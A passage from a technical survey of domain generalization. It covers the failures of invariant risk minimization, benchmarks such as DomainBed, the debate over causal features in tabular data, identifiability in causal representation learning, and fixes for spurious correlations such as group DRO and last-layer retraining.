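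where $\epsilon > 1$ sets how far from the training environments the invariant rule extends. With 100 environmental features and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about 4 inputs in a million. The penalty in IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, shrinks with $p^2$, so it barely registers the problem.

In a new environment far enough from all the training environments, the predictor applies the empirical risk minimization (ERM) rule to nearly every input. If the links between environmental features and labels have also reversed strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong on roughly 97 percent of inputs.

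This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the predictor memorise them. They also cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. Even so, the construction shows that the penalty, which is computed from training data, can't constrain what a flexible network does elsewhere.

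### The gap between IRM and its practical version

Kamath and colleagues found another failure, which more environments would not necessarily fix. They again used their two-input version of the colored digits. This time shape predicts the label correctly 90 percent of the time in every environment, and color does so 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 75 percent in the other.

Let $a$ be the prediction when both inputs are $+1$, and $b$ the prediction when shape is $+1$ and color is $-1$. Changing the sign of both inputs changes the sign of the prediction. Only two predictors satisfy the original IRM constraint. One always outputs zero, and the other has $a = b = 0.8$, so it ignores color.

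IRMv1 is weaker, because it checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help. With squared error, and a penalty heavy enough to act as a strict constraint, this amounts to two equations:

$$(a-b)(a+b-1.25) = 0, \qquad 0.9a^2 + 0.1b^2 - 0.9a + 0.1b = 0$$

They have four solutions. Two are the predictors that satisfy the original constraint. The other two, $(0.96, 0.29)$ and $(0.29, 0.96)$, depend on color. The first has the lowest training error of the four, so the practical version selects it. When color is right only 10 percent of the time, that solution's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the predictor that ignores color.

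The equations do not include the reliability of color, so adding more environments of this kind does not eliminate any of the four solutions. It can only change which one has the lowest training error. The wrong solution has the lowest error as long as color predicts the label correctly more than about 72 percent of the time on average. In experiments with real digit images, IRMv1 had about the same test error as ERM, so the failure was milder than the calculation predicts.

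Small errors in the data can also make the search fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the strict constraint yields the right predictor, and changed the reliability of shape from 75 percent to 75.5, 74.5 and 74.9 percent, with similarly small changes for color. The only predictor that then satisfied the constraint was the one that always outputs zero. A developer therefore needs a penalty strong enough to affect what the classifier learns but weak enough to tolerate noise, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose its strength.

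### When nobody recorded the environments

So far each example has come with a record of its environment. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that without such a record, or some other extra information, no method can tell from the data which features are invariant.

Suppose that in a pooled collection of colored digits, shape predicts the label correctly 75 percent of the time and color does so 85 percent of the time. The data could come from two environments where shape is right 75 percent of the time in both, while color is right 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. They could also come from two environments where color is right 85 percent of the time in both, while shape is right 70 percent of the time in one and 80 percent in the other. Both processes produce exactly the same distribution of shapes, colors and labels, so no algorithm can distinguish them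 using the pooled data, even with unlimited examples.

Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested each method in a new environment where the unstable feature predicted the correct label only 10 percent of the time. EIIL, a method for inferring the environments, trains an ordinary model and then divides the examples according to that model's errors.

| Method | Accuracy when shape is stable (%) | Accuracy when color is stable (%) |
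|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, with inferred environments | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, with recorded environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM given only the stable feature | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL assumes that an ordinary model will rely on the unstable feature. This is true for the original colored digits. In the other dataset, the ordinary model relies on color, which is stable there, so EIIL discards a stable feature.

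The extra information can be something like the time or place of collection instead of a list of environments. Lin and colleagues' own method uses such information to divide the data. Once the invariant features are known, the information must not help predict the label any further. It must also allow, for every unstable feature, some division of the data that exposes the instability. Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary for the method to work and, with some further assumptions, sufficient.

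They also trained models to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. Given seven annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender, their method had a worst test accuracy of 67.3 percent, compared with 47.6 percent for ERM and 75.0 percent for IRM with gender labels. With only one annotation, the method did no better than ERM.

### DomainBed and later benchmarks

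Theory shows that IRM can fail, but not how often it does on realistic data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ERM with eight methods designed for new environments, including IRM. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several environments, such as the photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random settings for every method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

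The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments, in percent, for three ways of choosing the settings.

| Settings chosen on | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best special method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
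| Data from the hidden environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No special method beat ERM by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM also outperformed the best published results they found on four of the datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7 percent against 84.5. They suspect the improvement came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation (training on randomly altered pictures) and careful tuning. They acknowledge that some competing methods might improve on ERM if given the same changes.

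On Colored MNIST, IRM had a clear advantage only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using the hidden environment. Settings are usually chosen by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. Color predicts the label better than digit shape does on that data, so the usual procedure selects a network that relies on color, even if IRM has produced a better one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

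DomainBed is a weaker test of invariance than its size suggests, because most of its datasets may contain few unreliable cues for methods to remove. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, a change of environment mostly changes how the pictures look and probably not how they relate to their labels. In PACS, for example, a sketch of a dog is harder to recognise than a photograph, but no cue's correlation with the label is known to reverse between environments, as color's does in Colored MNIST.

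Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with the earlier ones. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the strong performance of well-tuned ERM as the reason for running a similar comparison on data that combine several kinds of input. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a rerun of IB-ERM, a variant of ERM with an added information penalty, on wildlife photographs from different locations. IB-ERM's published accuracy was 56.4 percent, ten points above an earlier benchmark figure for ERM. In the rerun, IB-ERM scored 50.3 percent and ERM scored 49.0 percent. On pictures of household and office objects, ERM scored 67.1 percent and IB-ERM scored 65.6 percent.

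Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that combining several models, or averaging one model's weights over the course of training, substantially outperforms ERM. They argue that many specialized methods go wrong by discarding information. A representation that looks invariant across only a few training environments can still lack features needed in a new one. Combining models makes this loss less likely.

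Pretraining has also raised the baseline. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that a simple classifier trained by ERM on features from CLIP, a picture-and-caption model, averages 95.0 percent accuracy on PACS. Giving the classifier information about the environment usually raised accuracy, but only marginally for the largest models. However, CLIP's pretraining data may have included many sketches and cartoons, so PACS is no longer a clean test of new conditions. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises this leakage problem and warns that forcing a pretrained model to ignore differences between environments could erase useful features.

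### Causal features in tables of personal data

With photographs, a method has to find the causal features itself, but tables of personal data have named columns, so a person can select the likely causes. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset divided naturally into domains, also called environments.

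Nastl and Hardt called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider set, the "arguably causal" features, also included features that could plausibly be causes, or that might both affect the target and be affected by it. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The wider set added obesity, diet and exercise, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anticausal, because diabetes raises the risk of both.

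They then trained standard models, such as gradient-boosted decision trees and neural networks, on each set of features. In all 16 tasks, up to statistical error, models that used every available feature were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new one. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the strictly causal ones came last. The drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller with causal features than with the full set, and in seven tasks it was significantly larger. The one apparent exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model kept its accuracy steady by predicting the most common outcome.

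In all five tasks that had anticausal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. This is surprising because anticausal features alone were never significantly better than a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

Nastl and Hardt also tested automated causal methods. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four related methods never beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks with reported results.

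These comparisons call for caution because the sets of features differ greatly in size. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt compared five causal features with the full set of 7,491. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models mostly predicted the majority label, so their poor results are partly due to the lack of information in their features. Size doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the arguably causal set for hospital readmission contained 42 of the 46 features and still gave no advantage.

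Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a mistake in sorting the features could explain the result. They removed or added one feature at a time and tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets did significantly better than the full set of features in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill being tested, even though that feature is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

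### The reply

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) that the features called causal were often unstable. They looked at Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains, for the three tasks where the causal models lagged furthest behind. In the income task, place of birth and race had large shifts although both were classed as causal. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. A model that used all the features could therefore draw on reliable ones that the causal model lacked.

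They suggest that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features, or that unmeasured variables influenced both the features and the target. The theory guarantees stability only for the complete set of direct causes, and a dataset rarely contains them all. A feature can therefore be a cause even if its relation to the target shifts, because the shift may come from another cause that the plot leaves out.

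Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation with the equation

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the causal feature and $\mathbf{r}$ the non-causal ones. With $s = 1$ in both training and test data, the model that used all the features did better. When they changed $s$ to $-1$ in the test data, the causal model did better. As written, though, $\mathbf{r}$ helps to produce $y$, so it looks like a second set of causes whose effect reverses. The simulation shows that unstable features do harm, which neither side disputes.

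The reply successfully defends the theory, but Nastl and Hardt had written that their results do not contradict it, only that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. The instability that Machlanski and colleagues found is further evidence that the assumptions are unlikely to hold. Developers who pick features by asking experts what causes what will usually face the same incomplete lists and unmeasured influences. On present evidence, they would do better to use all the features.

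*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) develops the explanation based on unmeasured variables. Suppose states with higher incomes also have more generous food-stamp rules. In pooled data, richer households might then be more likely to receive food stamps, even though they are less likely to receive them within every state. In a simulation with this structure, IRM and ERM both got the direction of the relationship wrong, while a model given summary statistics for each environment got it right. Extra features can help in the same way if they carry information about the unmeasured variable, whether or not they are causes.

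Their evidence that this happens in the real datasets is weaker. They estimate how much the domain reveals about the label once the features are known, and report values of about 2 for most tasks. For a yes-or-no label this quantity can't exceed 1 bit, so the estimates must be wrong.

### When invariance helps

Ignoring an unstable cue improves accuracy only if the cue becomes less reliable than the remaining features. In the original Colored MNIST, shape is right 75 percent of the time, so a rule based on color does better wherever color is right more often than that, even if its reliability varies a lot. If color is right only 60 percent of the time, the shape rule is more accurate by 15 points, and if color is right only 10 percent of the time, by 65 points. Someone who expects only mild changes is therefore usually better off keeping the cue.

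Success also depends on how many unstable cues there are and how strongly they shift. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that special methods are better suited to data like Colored MNIST, where the cue is simple and shifts strongly, than to data like most of DomainBed, where the shifts are subtle and involve many features. Even with a simple cue, their advantage can be small. On a version of the colored digits with 500 training examples, IRM scored 72 percent in new conditions and ERM scored 69 percent. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91 and 90 percent.

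The training environments must also reveal that the cue is unreliable. Kamath and colleagues prove that two environments are almost always enough for the original IRM constraint if the inputs take finitely many values and the environments vary according to a sufficiently smooth formula. Developers rarely know whether these conditions hold, so a more direct safeguard is to find an environment where the cue points the other way. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tests this with colored digits. Adding a training environment where color was 70 percent reliable barely helped the baseline methods when the color cue was reversed in the test. Adding one where the cue was already reversed brought their worst accuracy much closer to their typical accuracy.

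## Can the hidden causes themselves be recovered from data?

Invariant risk minimization and its relatives look for one stable predictor of one label. A more ambitious approach is to work out which variables produced the data, so that the animal, the ground and the light in a photograph would each get a variable of their own. A developer could then build a classifier on the animal alone. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe an observation $X$, such as a photograph, as

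$$X = G(S_1, \ldots, S_n)$$

The $S_i$ are latent variables, unobserved quantities that shape the data, and $G$ is the unknown process that mixes them into pixels. Causal representation learning tries to recover the latent variables from raw observations, and sometimes also the causal graph, which shows which variables directly influence others.

### Why passive data are not enough

Suppose that two latent variables lie behind a collection of photographs, the size of the animal, $z_1$, and the brightness of the light, $z_2$. They are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now consider their sum and difference, rescaled:

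$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both $u$ and $v$ have variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard normal variables. On a plot, $z_1$ and $z_2$ form a round cloud of points, and $u$ and $v$ are the coordinates of the same points with the axes turned by 45 degrees.

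For any process that makes photographs from $z_1$ and $z_2$, another process makes the same photographs from $u$ and $v$ by first computing $z_1 = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2 = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. No number of photographs is therefore enough to determine which pair is real. It matters which pair a classifier uses, because one built on $u$ could change its answer when someone switched on a lamp.

Statisticians have known this problem for decades as the rotation of factors. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameters $\theta$ always give different distributions of data:

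$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2$$

Their simplest counterexample is a simulated coin that comes up heads when a hidden, normally distributed variable is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the variable's mean to its standard deviation, so no number of tosses can show whether both are 1 or both are 2.

If the latent variables are not normal and the mixing is linear, the rotation problem disappears. Two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. At the corner where the rotated variable $u$ is largest, the other rotated variable $v$ must be zero, so $u$ and $v$ are not independent and can be ruled out as the latent variables. Independent component analysis uses this kind of asymmetry to separate mixed signals.

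But photographs are not linear mixtures of sizes and brightnesses. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions. This is because, as *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains, for any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ one can construct a function of both that is independent of $x_1$. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, so height and this percentile could pass for two independent hidden causes. So could weight and height percentile among people of the same weight. By the same construction, the brightness of a single pixel could count as a hidden cause.

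Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that no method can separate the factors behind unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Some models separated the factors better than others, but there seemed to be no way to identify the better ones without supervision. Better separation also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks, which had been one reason for seeking it.

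### What a change reveals

Suppose someone now photographs larger animals, which shifts $z_1$ by 3 and leaves $z_2$ unchanged. Only one variable changes in the true description, but in the rotated one $u$ and $v$ both change by $3/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.1.

Both descriptions still fit the new photographs perfectly, so preferring the first requires an assumption. The assumption is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few causal mechanisms, which Schölkopf and colleagues call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. In their illustration, a finger moves and a cube falls. Many pixels change, but a description in terms of the finger and the cube changes in only a few places.

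The hypothesis can also lead to the wrong answer. If the new photographs came from a place where the animals were larger and the light was brighter, each by 3, then $u$ would change by about 4.2 and $v$ would not change. Someone who trusted the hypothesis would conclude that $u$ and $v$ were the real variables. This is a practical worry because a second hospital often has both different patients and different machines.

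Changes in variance are useful too. If the variance of $z_1$ rises from 1 to 4 and that of $z_2$ stays at 1, the covariance of $u$ and $v$ becomes $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so $u$ and $v$ are no longer independent, while $z_1$ and $z_2$ still are. But if both variances rise to 4, the covariance stays at zero and the change doesn't help tell the two pairs apart.

Hyvärinen and colleagues explain how this idea extends to nonlinear mixing. Independence has to hold separately in every segment of the data, such as a stretch of time, a country or a patient. Each segment adds constraints that a false set of variables has to meet. With enough segments, and enough variation between them, only the true variables are left, apart from some harmless ambiguities.

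### What counts as recovery

Data cannot determine the order of the latent variables or their units. A method that lists brightness before size, or measures size in inches, has lost nothing of importance. Researchers therefore say that a method recovers the variables up to permutation and rescaling if

$$\hat{z}_i = c_i\, z_{\pi(i)}, \qquad c_i \ne 0$$

for every $i$, where $\hat{z}_i$ is a recovered variable and $\pi$ reorders the true ones. With nonlinear mixing, an invertible function $\phi_i(z_{\pi(i)})$ usually takes the place of the factor $c_i$.

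A weaker goal is to recover blocks. If $B$ is a group of latent variables, block recovery requires only that

$$\hat{z}_{\hat{B}} = \Phi_B(z_B)$$

for some invertible function $\Phi_B$. The variables in the group may be scrambled with one another, but nothing from outside has leaked in. The pair $(u, v)$ fails the first definition and meets the second if size and brightness form one block. For a cow classifier, a block with everything about the animal and nothing about the ground or the light might be quite enough. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, consider block recovery the more realistic goal in many cases.

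### Which interventions suffice

Whether the hidden causes can be recovered depends largely on the kind of intervention. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, as when someone covers all the ground with sand. A soft intervention changes how the variable responds to its causes but leaves it connected to them, as when a drought thins the grass in pastures. The table shows some earlier theorems for data from several environments. For each theorem, the researchers also assumed that the environments differ enough.

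| Interventions | Assumptions about the data | What a method can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, one variable at a time | Linear mixing, linear equations between latent variables | Each variable mixed with its direct and indirect causes; which variables are causes of which, directly or indirectly |
| Soft, one variable at a time | Polynomial mixing, latent variables within fixed bounds | Each variable separately; the whole graph |
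| Hard, a matched pair for each variable | Any smooth, invertible mixing | Each variable separately |
| Soft, several variables at once | Any smooth, invertible mixing | Each variable mixed with certain neighbours; an undirected version of the graph |

Changing one variable at a time requires a number of environments at least proportional to the number of latent variables, $d$. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that a number proportional to $\log d$ is enough if interventions can change several variables at once. Their method also infers which variables each intervention changed.

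The interventions must separate every pair of variables, so that one environment changes the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Four environments are enough for six variables if each variable changes in a different pair of environments, such as 1 and 2, or 1 and 3. Four environments form six pairs, and for any two of these pairs, each includes an environment the other lacks. Similarly, 13 environments could separate 1,716 variables if each variable changed in a different set of six environments.

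Lee and colleagues assume linear mixing and linear equations between the latent variables. Their interventions hold the targeted variables constant, and their method also requires an environment without interventions. The variance of the noise in the latent variables must change by a different factor for each variable. The example of size and brightness shows why the factors must differ, since raising both variances to 4 gave no information about the latent variables. These conditions are better suited to experiments that switch off several genes at a time than to photographs.

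Most theorems in this field assume unlimited data, but Lee and colleagues also bound the error for a finite number of samples. They know of only one earlier bound for causal representations, from work on single-variable interventions. That earlier bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, replace linear mixing with any sufficiently smooth, invertible mixing and allow soft interventions on several unknown variables at once. But they assume that each latent variable is a function of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise, whose amount may also depend on those causes. They prove that the whole causal graph can then be recovered, though each variable may remain mixed with any direct cause that also directly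 influences everything the variable directly influences.

This leftover ambiguity could matter for the cow classifier. The region influences both the animal and the ground, and neither of those influences any other latent variable, so the condition on the region is trivially met. If the theorem's continuous variables adequately represent region, animal and ground, the recovered "animal" could be a blend of animal and region, and a classifier built on it could still misclassify a cow in a desert. Soft interventions don't remove the region's influence, so they never produce data in which the animal is independent of the region.

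The theorem also needs many environments. For three variables linked like these, one of its two conditions on the environments requires nine. Ng and colleagues checked their results only in simulations.

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) aims to recover the block of variables that the interventions affect. The interventions may be soft, and their targets may be multiple and unknown. The theorem requires that no variable in the block have a direct cause outside it, and that the interventions change the block's distribution in as many independent directions as the block has variables. Interventions on the animal alone would fail the first condition, because the region causes the animal and lies outside the block.

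Even a model that fits every observed environment may be wrong about the next one. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, study when two models that agree on all the observed conditions must also agree on a new one. They compare the distribution of the latent variables $c$ under a condition $a$ with that under a reference condition $a_0$:

$$\log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0)$$

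If two models fit the observed data equally well, some translation between their latent variables matches these differences for every observed condition. Yi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the models agree on a new condition exactly when the same translation also matches the difference for that condition. Whether it does depends on what else the developer assumes about how conditions act.

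### Tests on pictures

Acartürk and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm. The latent variables were the angles of its six joints, and the data were images from two cameras. The first test met all the usual assumptions, including a matched pair of hard interventions for each joint. The method's root-mean-square error over the six joints was about 19 degrees. A supervised network's error was about 16 degrees when trained with 5 percent of the labels (roughly 6,500 poses) and about 4 degrees with all of them. The method used no joint angles in training, though the researchers used 1,000 samples afterwards to set the scale and offset of each recovered variable.

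The researchers broke several assumptions in the second test. The data were continuous videos, and an attempt to move one joint also moved others. They measured how much of the variation in the target joints they could predict from the block of variables set aside for those joints. They could predict 61 percent with their method and 23 percent with a network trained only to reconstruct its input. The method lost some information, since the network's full set of variables predicted 67 percent with the method and 77 percent without it. Because the score applies to the block as a whole, it doesn't show whether the method separated one joint from another.

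Li and colleagues tested directly whether learned variables separate the hidden causes, using computer-generated scenes from the CausalVerse benchmark. They matched learned variables with true ones and averaged the correlations. The best average was 0.62 for images of a ball on a slope, which have seven latent variables, and 0.36 for robot videos, which have 57. Yet the learned variables taken together predicted the true ones well, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

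The rotation example shows how both can be true. Together, $u$ and $v$ determine size and brightness exactly, so $R^2$ is 1, but each alone correlates at only 0.71 with size or brightness. Similarly, the networks retained most of the information about the scenes but did not represent it in the right variables.

The training task made a large difference. When Li and colleagues kept the causal constraint on the video model fixed and changed only what the network had to predict, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.36. The theorems provide little guidance on which task to choose.

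### A real experiment with known causes

Tests like these need the true values of the latent variables, which are almost never available for real photographs. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, obtained them with a real optical experiment, a tunnel with a colored lamp at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarizing filters. A computer sets the red, green and blue brightness of the lamp and the angles of the filters, so the researchers know all five causes of every picture. An ordinary supervised network could recover the five settings from the pictures, which shows that the pictures contained the necessary information.

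Gamella and colleagues tested three methods from different branches of the field, and none recovered the causes consistently. One method, given 60,000 real pictures from six environments, reached an average correlation of only 0.285 with the true causes and produced a very different causal graph in each of five runs. When a simple simulator made the pictures from the same settings, the correlation rose to 0.891. The researchers attribute the difference to noise from the flickering lamp and the sensors, which violates the method's assumption that the same causes always give exactly the same picture.

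Another method combines several views of the same scene, such as pictures and sensor readings. It could not separate the angles of the two filters, even when one view contained a sensor reading that tracked one of the angles almost perfectly. Most of the methods did badly on the simulated data too, so noise can't fully explain the failures.

The tunnel experiment tests only one part of the theory, which is how causes turn into pictures. The relations among the five causes came from a computer program that the researchers could write to suit each method. That should have made the task easier, and the pictures are much simpler than photographs of animals. The methods date from 2024 or earlier. Later ones may cope better with noise, but the 2026 tests on robot arms and rolling balls again used simulated scenes.

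### Which variable the label should follow

Suppose a future method recovered every latent variable behind a collection of photographs of carved stones, including the mineral, the color, the polish and the lighting. The variables would have no names or particular order, so a person would first have to identify the mineral among them. The labels might not show which variable "jade" depends on, because the color could fit them as well as the mineral does, just as the ground fitted the labels in the photographs of cows and camels.

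The method might also have failed to find a separate variable for the mineral. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the variables a method can extract, and how finely it can divide them, depend on the changes and interventions in the data. If polished jadeite and polished nephrite gave identical photographs, the theorems of Lee, Ng, Acartürk and their colleagues would not apply, because they assume that different latent values always produce different observations.

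Schölkopf and colleagues add that the right level of detail depends on the task. Even a perfectly recovered mineral variable, with separate values for jadeite, nephrite and glass, doesn't determine whether "jade" should cover one of those values or two, because a carver and a mineralogist could want different answers.

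## How can a boundary drawn by surface cues be corrected?

Most practical repairs are meant only to settle which feature the label should follow, not to recover the hidden variables. The training labels can't settle this, so a developer has to add information from another source, such as the second model that judged an agent's web searches. What the developer can add depends mostly on how much they already know about the cue.

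### When every training picture has a label for the cue

Suppose the developer knows that the ground is a surface cue and has recorded it for every training picture. The pictures then fall into groups, one for each combination of animal and ground. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest error in whichever group has the highest:

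$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$. Suppose the ground matches the animal in 95 percent of pictures. The ground rule is right on those and wrong on the rest. Shapes are harder to read, so the shape rule is wrong 8 percent of the time in every group. ERM selects the ground rule because its average error is 5 percent, compared with 8 percent for the shape rule. Group DRO selects the shape rule because its error in its worst group is 8 percent, compared with 100 percent for the ground rule. The group DRO algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high error during training, and takes larger steps on pictures from those groups.

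In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, which Sohoni and colleagues also used to test George. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the collection by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land.

With ordinary training settings, group DRO did not reliably improve on ERM. A large network can memorise every exception, which brings the training error close to zero in every group and so satisfies both objectives. On celebrity photographs with hair color as the label and gender as the cue, ERM and group DRO both fit the training data almost perfectly and scored 41.1 percent on the worst group in the test. Waterbirds was a partial exception, with group DRO scoring 76.9 percent on the worst group and ERM 60.0.

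Sagawa and colleagues then made memorising harder on Waterbirds by multiplying the usual penalty on large weights by 10,000, so that no network could fit every picture. The ERM network fit the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3 percent, while group DRO's rose to 84.6 percent. Because small groups lose more accuracy between training and test, they also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's error, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's size. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4 percent on the worst group, compared with 63.7 percent for ERM, but its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5 percent compared with 97.0 percent.

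A simpler method is to sample from every group equally often. On Waterbirds, this worked nearly as well as group DRO, with 88.0 percent accuracy on the worst group. On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8 percent, slightly below ERM and 13 points below group DRO.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO requires a label for the cue on every training picture, but a much smaller set of labels can be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small, separate set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. The last layer only takes a weighted sum of the features that the rest of the network computes, so retraining it is quick and has a single setting to tune. Worst-group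 accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, and average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent.

A new last layer can't create features, so for this repair to succeed, the original network must already have computed features of the bird and given them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network that scored 73.8 percent on the worst group of ordinary test pictures scored 93.7 percent on the grey ones, close to the 95.5 percent of a network trained only on grey pictures. Even a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds scored 94 percent on grey pictures, though only 38.4 percent on ordinary ones.

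They also found that the network's score for a picture was roughly a score for the bird plus a score for the background. Suppose a water bird adds 2 points towards the answer "water bird" and a land background subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network answers "land bird". Halving the background's weight raises the total to 0.5 and corrects the answer.

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so their bird features may come more from pretraining than from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the surface cue, and the bottom half showed the object that determined the label. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied on it alone and scored zero on the worst group. With a new last layer, they could classify the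 bottom half accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the cue didn't match the label in 1 percent of the training pictures, networks with a new last layer could classify cars and trucks too, almost as well as a network trained without the cue.

A network may lack the feature that matters if the surface cue perfectly predicts the label in training and the feature is hard to learn. In other cases the network has the feature, but the last layer is only part of the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with swapped styles, the share of answers that followed shape rose from 21.4 to 34.0 percent, a much smaller rise than Geirhos and colleagues got by retraining the whole network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tried last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that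 it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023).

### When the cue is known but the training pictures have no labels for it

A developer may suspect the ground without having recorded it for thousands of pictures. Clusters of a network's internal numbers can stand in for the missing labels, as they did in George. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use something simpler, the mistakes of a first network. They train it with ERM for a limited time and collect the set $E$ of training pictures that it gets wrong. They then train a second network that counts each of those pictures $\lambda$ times:

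$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The idea depends on networks learning the cue first, so that their early mistakes are often exceptions to it. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 water birds pictured on land. Birds on mismatched backgrounds made up nearly half of its mistakes but only 5 percent of the training pictures. A network that trains for too long memorises the exceptions and stops getting them wrong.

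Most of the other mistakes were water birds on water, which fit the cue. Liu and colleagues think the network missed them because water birds are the rarer class. Removing these pictures from $E$ lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 80.7 percent, so part of the benefit comes from correcting the imbalance between the two labels. The early mistakes probably also include mislabelled pictures, which this method could give many times the usual weight.

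The table shows Waterbirds results that Kirichenko and colleagues collected. The tuning set consists of labelled pictures that developers hold back to choose settings.

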